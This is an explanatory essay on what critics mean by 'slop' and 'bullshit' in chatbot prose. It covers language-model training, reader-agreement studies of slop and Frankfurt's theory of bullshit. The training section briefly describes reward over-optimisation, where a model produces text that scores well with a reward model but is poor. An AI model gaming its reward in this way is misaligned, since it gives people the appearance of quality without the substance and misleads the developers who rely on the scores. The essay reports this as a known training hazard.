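# Slop and bullshit in chatbot prose: what the words mean and whether the fault has an identifiable mechanism

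## How chatbots learn to write, and what would count as a mechanism

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers that its developers have fitted to an enormous amount of text. Critics call their prose "slop" or "bullshit". "Slop" is text that a reader judges low in substance or care and typical of AI output. "Bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, is speech made without regard for whether it is true.

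Suppose a librarian who plans to lend out drills and ladders asks a chatbot what share of the tools will go missing in a year. Here is an invented answer, in a manner that many users will recognise:

> Tool loss is an important consideration for any lending programme. Studies consistently show that libraries with clear policies and engaged communities experience significantly fewer losses. By balancing accessibility with accountability, you can build a collection that serves your neighbours for years to come.

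The answer's grammar is faultless and its tone assured, but one complaint is that it contains very little information. The librarian asked for a number and didn't get one, and a sensible person could have guessed most of the rest. Another complaint is that the middle sentence refers to studies without identifying any. That sentence may well be true, but nothing in the answer suggests that it would have read any differently if no such studies existed.

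Padding and unsupported claims can occur separately. A bare "6.3 per cent" with no evidence behind it has no padding, but it is worse on truth than the paragraph above. Three pages of filler around a figure from a real library's records would be padded, but the figure would be sound. An explanation of why chatbots pad therefore need not explain why they make claims without evidence, or vice versa. Both explanations have to start from how a chatbot produces a sentence.

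### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens are usually chosen by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that most often appears side by side. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so a new symbol, d, replaces it and the string becomes "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three to five. On real text, the same procedure gives a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

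Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Training consists of running the model over real documents and measuring how badly it predicted them, by a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss L, and one to which it gave a low probability adds a lot. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower L. Meta trained its Llama 3 models this way on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues.

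A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take the words "Each year the library loses about", and pretend that only four tokens can follow.

| Next token | Probability | Loss if the document has this token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| five | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| two | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
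| forty | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

If the document goes on with "two", this step adds 1.61 to the loss, and the adjustment makes "two" somewhat likelier in contexts of this kind. The comparison is with the document. Whether the library really lost two tools appears nowhere in the formula. (How much follows from that is a matter of dispute, since documents are mostly about the world and a good predictor of them has to pick up a good deal about it.)

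To write, the program runs the predictor in a loop. It picks the next token, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end. Under "greedy" decoding, the program always picks the likeliest token, here "ten". Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question would yield "ten" four times in ten and "forty" one time in ten. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the likeliest token more strongly and a high one makes the probabilities more equal, as the last two columns show. Under either method, the loop cannot change a token it has already added and can only add a correction afterwards.

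### From predictor to chatbot

A model with only this training is called a base model, and it is poor at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. In another example, the base version of Llama 3.1 continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush's name, then produces text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

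Dialogue tuning turns such a model into a chatbot. It begins with example conversations, which developers format with a fixed template that marks where each user message and assistant reply begins. The loss is the same as before, except that it usually counts only the reply tokens, so the model learns to predict answers and not questions. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare answers, and the demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts. Newer sets are far larger and have a different origin. Lambert puts the one for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at around a million examples, most of them the output of other models, so a new chatbot may inherit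 some of its manner from older ones.

Next comes the reward model, a language model with its output altered so that it gives a single score for an answer. It learns from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model then has to fit a simple rule for how scores relate to choices:

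P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the rule gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same odds, because only the difference matters. Training lowers −log P for the choices the labellers made. Any two of the InstructGPT training labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Where the criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in the training labels, which the reward model learned from, and asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluations.

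In the last step of the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the new model writes. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's reward. Developers accept this penalty because the score is only a proxy for quality. Maximising the score without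 restraint can produce text that scores well but is no good, a failure Lambert discusses as over-optimisation.

The reward model normally scores an answer as a whole, so it can discourage a filler sentence in an otherwise useful reply only by scoring the entire reply lower. People don't read most of what the chatbot writes at this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

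Some tasks need no model of human taste, because a program can check the answer. Lambert's example is the sum of the primes below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the reply, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the checker runs the program on test cases. Training samples several attempts at each problem, shifts the model towards those that passed, and returns to the same problems repeatedly. Many developers drop the KL penalty here, since a correctness check is harder to exploit than a reward model. In the plain version, the check covers only the final number, not the prose around it. It is also hard to see how a program could grade the advice to the librarian. Lambert contrasts the primes problem with a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone or something has to judge clarity, accuracy and completeness.

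Chatbots of 2026 have been through all of these stages, often in many rounds. In one recent pattern that Lambert describes, developers train a set of specialist models and then use all of them to teach a single final model. The leading companies do not publish their full recipes. An empty paragraph is therefore the joint product of several stages, and a reader cannot tell from the paragraph which of them is responsible.

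### Three places to look for a cause

A developer also cannot look up the reason inside the network. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, people specify how a model learns, by designing the training procedure, but not what it learns. Identifying a mechanism here means naming a cause definite enough that changing it changes the behaviour as predicted. Researchers have looked for such causes at three levels.

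One is the incentive in training. For example, one might claim that labellers favour long answers, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and RLHF then makes replies longer. Anyone can construct such an argument from the formulas above, which makes it attractive but weak. It shows only what training would favour, other things being equal. The labellers may not have the assumed preference, and the KL penalty or a later stage may cancel the effect.

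A second level is measurable behaviour. Researchers give the same prompts to a model before and after one stage of training, or to two models that differ in only one respect, and compare measures such as words per answer or the share of claims that a search confirms. A well-controlled comparison links the fault to a stage, but it doesn't show what in that stage caused the fault or what changed inside the network.

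The third level is a component of the network itself: a single unit, a group of units, or a pattern in the internal activity that researchers can read while the model writes, and sometimes suppress or amplify. The charge of bullshit depends heavily on this level. Ouyang and colleagues observed in 2022 that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief", and that they had no way to infer a belief from a black box, so they measured whether statements were true instead. Researchers who want to get closer to measuring honesty need a stand-in for belief, such as the probability a model gives to a statement or the reading of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity.

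The nearest published parallel to this scheme comes from cognitive science. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's division between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a language model, the top level is the training objective and the bottom level is units and circuits. The middle level goes further than the behavioural level described above, because it tries to infer the procedure from the behaviour, whereas a before-and-after comparison only measures whether a number changed. In either scheme, explanations at different levels are compatible. If an incentive lengthens replies, something in the network must produce the extra length, and finding that component would not refute the explanation based on the incentive.

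### The test

The same test applies at every level: change the supposed cause, hold the rest as steady as possible, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicted. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a demanding version of this standard for explanations of network internals. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), sets out the conditions. An explanation must refer to real entities within the model, trace a causal chain step by step rather than rely on a correlation, and make predictions that could fail. It must also concern the network and not, for example, the sampling method. That last condition suits a definition of a research field, but it is too narrow for the complaints about chatbot prose. If changing the sampling temperature fixed the librarian's answer, temperature would count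 as a cause even though it is outside the network.

The prediction has to be specific. If the hypothesis about length explains padding, retraining a chatbot with a reward model that gives no credit for length should make its answers shorter while keeping their content. If the answers get shorter but are just as empty, the hypothesis explains only the word count. If researchers suppress a component and the stock phrases disappear, they need to check that the model can still answer ordinary questions, because crude damage to a network would remove stock phrases along with everything else. When a probe can read truth or falsehood off a model's internal activity, the information is present, but the model may not use it when it writes. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions about a network from the presence of information in it.

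Even a well-run intervention can mislead researchers about how many causes there are. If example conversations and human ratings both encourage padding, removing either may reduce it, even though neither is the only cause. But if either is enough to produce padding by itself, removing just one may change nothing, and researchers will wrongly conclude that it wasn't a cause.

An experiment that tries to reduce slop also has to measure it. Words per answer are easy to count, but slop is a reader's judgment, so the experiment needs readers who roughly agree on which answers are slop.

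## What people mean by slop, and whether readers agree on it

### The word

People use "slop" for at least two complaints, one about how a text reads and the other about how somebody behaved in sending it out. According to Merriam-Webster, as cited in Smithsonian magazine (2025), the word meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste, of the kind fed to pigs, in the 1800s. It later came to mean anything of little value. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, a study of how Reddit users talk about AI slop, trace the word further back, to about 1400 and Old English words for dung and slime. They also found it in archives of the anonymous forum 4chan, starting in February 2010. Over the following decade it was an insult for films and other culture that looked lazily made.

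The programmer and blogger Simon Willison helped attach the word to AI. In May 2024, his post *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) shared a tweet by the user @deepfates, who had noticed "slop" becoming for AI output what "spam" was for email. Willison likes and uses language models, but he thinks it rude to share generated material that nobody has reviewed. Pixel Envy's *Slop Is a Good Name for Unwanted A.I.-Generated Material* quotes the post's central sentence, which reserves the word for content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". An index page on Willison's blog, *41 posts tagged "slop"*, shortens this to "both unrequested and unreviewed". Later that month, Willison (2024) told the *Guardian* he hoped the name would make people see publishing such content as bad behaviour, as "spam" had done for unwanted marketing.

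*The word of the year is ‘slop,’ Merriam-Webster says* (Furman, 2025) reports that the dictionary chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025 and defines it as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity with AI. This definition doesn't depend on who asked for the content or whether anyone checked it. The librarian wanted to know how many of her tools would go missing and got a paragraph of generalities. That paragraph is probably slop by Merriam-Webster's definition, but it isn't by Willison's, because she had asked for it. If she pasted it unread into a report for her trustees, they would have received slop by either definition.

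Office workers call that last case "workslop". Merriam-Webster's list of the year's slop, quoted in FOX6's *Here's what Merriam-Webster named its word of the year for 2025*, includes workslop reports "that waste coworkers' time". *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) describes workslop as work that looks competent but has little substance, from people who were once diligent, and cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article titled "AI-Generated 'Workslop' Is Destroying Productivity". The sender of a workslop memo saves time, but a colleague then has to work out whether it means anything.

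### What the critics object to

Several critics complain that polish is no longer a sign of quality. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim said this of his own field in a December 2025 essay on "science slop", which Language Log's *Slop* (2025) quotes. He predicted a wave of papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct" and whose results impress because the formalism is sophisticated. The essay's title nonetheless calls the new era exciting, and Oppenheim expected AI to speed up the best researchers as well as amplify the worst habits of the rest.

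Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) make a similar charge against fiction and poetry written by language models in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They adopt the philosopher Tomas Kulka's account of kitsch as work that appeals to stock emotions, uses a competent but conventional form, and adds nothing to what its audience already associates with the subject. They illustrate it with two stories. In the human original, a man drinks on a park bench for hours, hiding the bottle whenever joggers come into view. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, worked from a one-sentence summary of the premise and wrote about a man named Sam, who sits in a dark room with whiskey in one hand and his dead daughter's stuffed lion in the other. By the last paragraph, "a flicker of resolve began to stir". The sentences are fine, but the lion is the first object most people would think of, and the comfort comes when a reader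 expects it.

Other critics list smaller habits. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked frequent users to tell AI articles from human ones and explain their decisions. Participants mentioned sentence structure in 35.9 per cent of cases, pointing to too many sentences built on "not only but also" and too many lists of exactly three items. They mentioned conclusions in 13.1 per cent, because the AI articles tended to end by repeating themselves in a hopeful tone. One participant doubted an article's quotations because "every expert speaks the same way".

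The same tidiness shows in how whole articles are organised. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 posts that five models wrote from briefs based on the originals. Madler, who works at the company Sitefire, ignored wording and scored features such as the order of points and the kind of evidence. A classifier using only these features scored 97.0 out of 100 at separating human from AI posts (macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms). When each model reworded its own posts, the score fell only to 96.1. The AI posts shared what Madler calls a "tidy, self-announcing shape", while human posts were more likely to have unusual structures.

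People object to these habits partly because they appear whether or not they suit the occasion, and partly because readers have already seen them many times. None of the habits makes a text bad by itself. A clear structure can help a reader, and many good speeches contain lists of three.

### A case for taking slop seriously

Kommers and colleagues think that critics have been too quick to dismiss slop. They don't offer a strict definition, because they doubt that any boundary will separate slop cleanly from everything else. Instead they give three features that typical cases share, as members of a family share a nose or a chin:

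- Superficial competence: the content looks as if it took skill, but it lacks substance, craft or anything its maker wanted to communicate.
- Asymmetric effort: it took far less work than the same thing would have taken without AI.
- Mass producibility: it belongs to a system that can turn out such content in bulk for a mass audience, even when each item is personal.

Only the first of these concerns the content itself, and even there the reader has to infer the lack of communicative intent. The other two concern how the content was produced, so a reader who guesses wrongly about a memo's origin will also misjudge the effort that went into it.

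Kommers and colleagues first defend slop on economic grounds. Many people would enjoy something so specific that nobody could afford to make it for them, such as a realistic picture of themselves walking on the moon or a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger. When production costs almost nothing, these things become worth making, even if they are mediocre. The argument is convincing for the moon picture, because the person who wants it also gets it. It is weaker for workslop, because the abundance of material shows that writers gain from producing it, while readers may gain nothing. Kommers and colleagues include bored employees, scientists with incremental papers and dictators in need of propaganda among the people whom slop might serve, so they are not claiming that every use is good.

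The second argument is aesthetic. Critics have been wrong about popular forms before and could be wrong again. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch as mechanical, formulaic culture that exploited genuine culture, and his examples included the songs of Tin Pan Alley and the paintings of Norman Rockwell. Those songs now belong to the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has a museum. But most Tin Pan Alley songs are forgotten, and the ones that people still sing had songwriters who worked on them. The history is a good reason not to dismiss a whole genre in advance, though it does little to show that a typical blog post is any good.

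Some people enjoy slop. Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, mostly about images and videos, and found enjoyment in 68 of them. One user praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". Slop may be less appealing in prose.

### Three editors and a yes-or-no question

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out what readers mean by slop. Shaib and colleagues first asked 19 experts to define the word. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, and the rest in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Only 11 had come across the word in connection with AI. From the answers, and after discussion with professional copy-editors, Shaib and colleagues identified seven types of fault, which they call codes.

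| Code | The fault | An example, mostly from the editors' guide |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The text misses the question or its own purpose | A runner asks how to improve a marathon time and learns that running is good for the heart |
| Density | Many words carry little information | An opening about "today's fast-paced modern world" |
| Factuality | A claim is false or invented | A Harvard professor's study, when the professor does not exist |
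| Bias | The text is one-sided, or has no viewpoint where it needs one | Economic reforms that were "universally beneficial" |
| Structure | Words or patterns repeat | Three sentences in a row about success |
| Coherence | The parts do not connect | Remarks on polar bears, ice cream and winter sports in a paragraph on climate |
| Tone | The language is unnatural, wordy or wrong for the occasion | "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", where "The puddle had dried up" would do |

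Three of the copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then read news articles and short answers to search queries. The news set mixed human articles with AI versions, some written by models told to avoid the usual signs of AI. For each text, an editor said whether it was slop overall, then highlighted faulty passages and labelled each passage with one or more codes. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that Shaib and colleagues could check how much the editors agreed.

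On the overall verdict, the editors barely agreed at all. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called about 36 per cent of texts slop. Two people who labelled texts at random at that rate would agree on 54 in 100, both saying yes to 13 and no to 41. With the same rate of yes answers, a kappa of 0.11 means agreeing on 59 in 100.

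Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare, as Shaib and colleagues warn, but the rarer answer here, at 36 per cent, was not very rare. Gwet's AC1, which handles the problem better, was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed somewhat more on news alone, where the best pair reached a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.42, though another pair's kappa was still below zero.

The editors agreed more about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, between 64 and 80 per cent of one editor's highlighting overlapped with another's. These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because the calculation doesn't correct for chance and counts full agreement wherever neither editor highlighted anything. One editor also marked more than three times as many passages per article as another (12.6 against 3.7), which makes overlap more likely. Still, it seems that experienced readers can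 notice the same weak paragraph and disagree about whether it ruins the article.

Readers did not always agree about what was wrong with the paragraph. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was reasonable for factuality (0.75), bias (0.73), density (0.55) and coherence (0.51). It was poor for relevance and tone (both 0.24) and worst for structure (0.15), though relevance and tone were among the best predictors of the overall verdict.

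Across the whole collection, all seven codes were associated with a verdict of slop, relevance most strongly and density and tone only slightly less. The more passages the editors highlighted, the likelier the verdict (a correlation of 0.63). Some of that correlation may come from the procedure, since editors were instructed to highlight passages if they had judged the text to be slop. The editors had different priorities. One responded to thin, irrelevant, false or one-sided content. For another, only density reliably predicted the verdict, and for the third no code did.

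The significant faults also depended on the kind of text. In news, they were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In answers to search queries, which averaged 55 words, factual errors and poor structure counted most. This makes sense, because someone who wants a quick fact minds a wrong one more than a dull sentence, and 55 words leave little room for padding.

Shaib and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify slop as the editors had. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, none of them a current model, read the same guide and gave overall verdicts. Their kappas against the human labels were between −0.01 and 0.03. That alone would prove little, because the editors hardly agreed with each other, and no judge can match labels that are mostly noise. But the models were also far more lenient, calling between 3 and 8 per cent of texts slop, while the editors called about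 a third slop. When GPT-5 looked for one code at a time, it found faults in about as many articles as the editors had, but it marked 374 passages to their 135, and mostly different ones. A simple statistical model that used only grammatical features, such as the depth of the sentence structure, did better than guessing. Given one slop text and one other, it would rate the slop text as more likely to be slop about two times in three.

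These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use a chatbot to detect slop automatically. They would also worry a developer who uses one chatbot to grade another's prose, since a lenient grader would let most of the padding through.

### Counting what can be counted

Even if readers can't agree on whether a text is slop overall, a researcher can still count its individual features. For *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models 112 writing tasks, such as declining a discount by email or telling a manager about a delay, and sampled up to ten attempts at each, for a total of 19,928 outputs. All three work at Slashy, a startup that sells an AI email client and chooses among such models for its product. They disclose this conflict of interest.

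They measured four things on a scale from 0 to 100. Length (C) is how far outputs run over the upper word limit in the task. Repeated openers (T) is how often a model's attempts at the same task begin with the same five words. If six attempts out of ten do so, the score is 56, after a correction for the fact that one attempt in ten always matches itself. Rhythm (R) is how much more uniform the paragraph lengths are than in human writing, and stock constructions (L) covers 16 patterns such as "reach out" and the em dash. The human yardsticks for these last two are texts from before ChatGPT, including emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A weighted sum gives the total:

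slop score = 0.35C + 0.30T + 0.20R + 0.15L

Roongta and colleagues chose the weights themselves. With these weights, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the best (lowest) score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the worst, 40.6. When the researchers tried 500 other random sets of weights, none reproduced the full order. Mistral Large still came last in 97 per cent of the trials, mainly because more than nine in ten of its attempts at a typical task began identically. Kimi K2.6 still came first in 58 per cent. The order also changed with the type of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score of any model in workplace chat (13.5) but one of the worst on social posts (40.4).

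The individual measures are more informative than the ranking. Every model's median output was below the word limit. The length scores came from a few extreme cases, such as three replies from DeepSeek V4 Pro that ran past 2,000 words when the task asked for 25 to 70. So these models don't habitually exceed a length limit when given one. The librarian didn't give one, and these results don't show whether the models pad without a limit or whether a short answer has any substance.

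Some well-known signs of AI had also faded. In each type of writing, the median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than the human texts did. The main exception was the em dash, which models still used more. Part of that gap may be due to the age and typography of the human texts, since people seldom typed em dashes in casual messages in 2019.

Roongta and colleagues found more varied vocabulary in AI text than in human text, although critics often describe AI prose as verbally impoverished. They had considered low variety of words as a fifth measure, but dropped it after every model scored above the human texts in all four types of writing, 72 comparisons out of 72, on MTLD, a standard measure of how long a text can go before its words start to repeat. The human chat messages and tweets were very short, which can distort the measure. But in email, where lengths were similar, the models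 ranged from 107 to 150 and the human texts averaged 102. A shortage of different words therefore doesn't explain why AI prose feels monotonous. Mistral Large had an average vocabulary for a model and the most repetitive openings of all.

It is unclear whether any of this corresponds to what readers dislike. Visitors to a public website compared pairs of outputs and picked the sloppier one, and the resulting model ratings had almost no correlation with the slop score (−0.12). There were too few votes to settle the question, and 15 of the 18 ratings fell within the range expected by chance if all the models were equally sloppy.

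### Hard cases

The definitions disagree most usefully at the edges. The table applies four of them, read strictly, to four cases.

| Case | Willison | Merriam-Webster | Kommers and colleagues | Shaib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A padded chatbot answer to the librarian's question | No, she asked for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A padded report that a person wrote | No | No | No | No, but their guide says human writing can be "sloppy" too |
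| An accurate but pointless AI article, posted unread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A good AI story, posted unread | Yes | No | No | No |

The padded human report is the hardest row to classify. If it has every fault of the librarian's answer, it seems arbitrary to withhold the word "slop" because a person typed it. Some of the 19 experts were willing to apply the word to human writing. One described human slop as rambling prose or excessive marketing copy, but excluded rough first drafts because the offence was the "brazen publishing" of something that wastes a reader's time. *Science or Slop?* (2026) provides some evidence that human and AI writing share these faults. Its slop score, meant to identify AI-written research papers, also tended to be lower for human-written papers that reviewers had rated more highly, so it was detecting weaknesses that reviewers already minded in human work.

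Yet readers often use "slop" to accuse a text of being written by AI, and they do so inaccurately. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, studied 25 million comments on Hacker News and Reddit from 2023 to 2026. The share of AI accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" now makes up 94 per cent of those labels. Older insults for fake comments, such as "shill", showed no such rise. Miklian and Katsos then compared accused comments with similar ones that no one had accused. Features that statistically separate AI from human prose did not predict which human comments users accused. Programs such as Madler's can find a real difference between the two, but accusers aren't responding to it. Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusation mainly serves to police who belongs.

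WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who had to defend her comments about a dozen times in five months against the charge that a chatbot wrote them. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), some book reviewers use "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic or repetitive writing. This reverses the usual inference, because they conclude from dull prose that a machine must have written it.

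A text can be accurate and still be slop. Telling a marathon runner that exercise improves cardiovascular health is true but probably not useful to the runner. In the news articles that Shaib's editors judged, irrelevance and padding were significant predictors of whether they called a text slop, but factual errors were not. Errors mattered a great deal in the short answers, so falsehood can also make a text slop. Slop therefore differs from hallucination, in which a model presents something false or unsupported as fact.

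The last case is good AI text, which is common enough. Klinge and colleagues compared ten prize-winning short stories with ten that GPT-4o had written from the same premises. Participants didn't know which were which, and they preferred the AI stories 67 per cent of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also reports a preference for AI text over the work of expert writers. Most definitions of slop exclude such work, but some readers would include it. In 35 of the 516 Reddit items that Li and Banks analysed, the objection was that the content lacked a human origin, which better execution would not have changed.

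The same experiment shows how much a verdict can depend on the judge's definition of the word. Klinge and colleagues also asked participants to choose one of four definitions of kitsch, then say which story in each pair was kitschier. The AI story got 85 per cent of the votes from those who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged content, but 32 per cent from those who took it to mean bad art. In an earlier round without the choice of definitions, it got 51 per cent overall, which looked like indifference but came from two groups cancelling each other out. Nobody has run this test on "slop", but the editors' near-zero kappas could come from a similar split.

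### What sort of property slop is

In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw calls the phrase "an unproductively ambiguous term" and wants critics to be more specific. He is right if the aim is to find causes. Slop is more like tedium than a misspelling, because it depends on the reader as well as the text. Three editors could highlight many of the same sentences because the text plays a part, but so do what the reader came for and how many similar things she has read. What she believes about the author may also matter.

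This doesn't make the verdict arbitrary, since a reader who calls the librarian's answer slop can point to the missing number, and the librarian would agree. But it does mean that experimenters can't change "slop" directly. They can instead change how much information an answer contains, or whether it addresses the question, and then ask particular readers with a particular purpose whether they still object. Removing one of these faults may not change the verdict.

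Readers object partly to repetition across many answers. An email that opens by thanking the recipient for their message is fine, but the opening becomes tiresome when every email uses it. A rater who sees only two answers to one prompt, as in the comparisons that train a reward model, can't notice this repetition. To study it, researchers have to sample a model many times on the same task and compare the results.

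## Frankfurt's account of bullshit and its rivals

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, locates the fault in the speaker's attitude to the truth, so a bullshitter's words may be accurate. Calling a paragraph bullshit in this sense, the best-known one in philosophy, is a claim about its writer, whereas a reader can call it slop from the text alone. The essay first came out in 1986 and became a surprise bestseller as a small book in 2005. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and some think the fault is in the words.

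### The liar and the bullshitter

One of Frankfurt's examples is an orator who gives a bombastic Fourth of July speech about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance of its Founding Fathers. The orator wants people to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country's origins, and he says whatever will have that effect. He cares little what the audience believes about the Founders. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make them believe anything he thinks is false.

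Another case comes from a memoir by Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After having her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt admits that Wittgenstein may have been joking, and that if he was serious he was absurdly intolerant. But Frankfurt thinks the complaint is intelligible. Pascal did feel bad, so she wasn't lying, and she hadn't made a careless mistake either. She had described her feelings without trying to get the description right. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

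A liar can't be indifferent to the truth in this way. To claim falsely that his empty pocket holds twenty dollars, he needs a belief about what is in it, and he has to make the lie fit with what the listener already knows. A bullshitter needs no such belief, and can make up the surrounding facts as well. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides his attempt to make people believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to", as Frankfurt puts it, by hiding that he doesn't much care whether his statements are true.

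Suppose a consultant writes to the librarian, "Your library loses five per cent of its tools a year." If he has misread the loan records, this is an error. If the records show ten per cent and he writes five to please her, it is a lie. If he never opened the records and chose five because it sounded reasonable, it is bullshit, even if the records do show five. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is fake only because of how it was made. The consultant's sentence is not slop in any of these cases, since it is short and answers the question.

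Frankfurt thinks bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. Honest people and liars both respond to the facts as they understand them, whether to report or misrepresent them, but bullshitters ignore them. He suggests that someone who bullshits often may lose the habit of attending to how things are. The essay gives no evidence for this psychological guess, which concerns only the effect on the speaker. A listener might well prefer bullshit to a carefully chosen lie, because bullshit is sometimes true by luck.

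Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, gives a reason that does concern listeners. He sets aside Frankfurt's talk of carelessness and treats bullshitting as deceiving by hinting, as when the orator implies his own patriotism without asserting it. An accuser can hold a liar to his words, but if the accused bullshitter truthfully answers that he never said any such thing, the accuser has to show what the bullshitter meant to suggest.

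### Four conditions and four counterexamples

The philosopher Andreas Stokke has summarised Frankfurt's view in four conditions:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to deceive the audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

The Fourth of July orator satisfies all of them, but critics have found a counterexample to each.

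Thomas Carson argues that bullshitters need not be indifferent to truth, and his example is a politician's answer that *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova 2024) quotes at length. An interviewer asks the politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected a right to abortion until 2022. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who disagree with her. So she says that there are many things to consider, that the court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. Her answer is clearly bullshit, yet she is careful to say nothing false, because she doesn't want anyone to catch her doing so on television.

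A defender of Frankfurt could reply that she cares about truth only as a way of staying out of trouble. Frankfurt's essay allows a bullshitter to pay attention to the facts as far as he needs to to get away with what he says. But Cova points out that this reply applies to too many people. A student who learns the right answers only for the grade also cares about truth as a means to something else, and nobody would call her correct answers bullshit.

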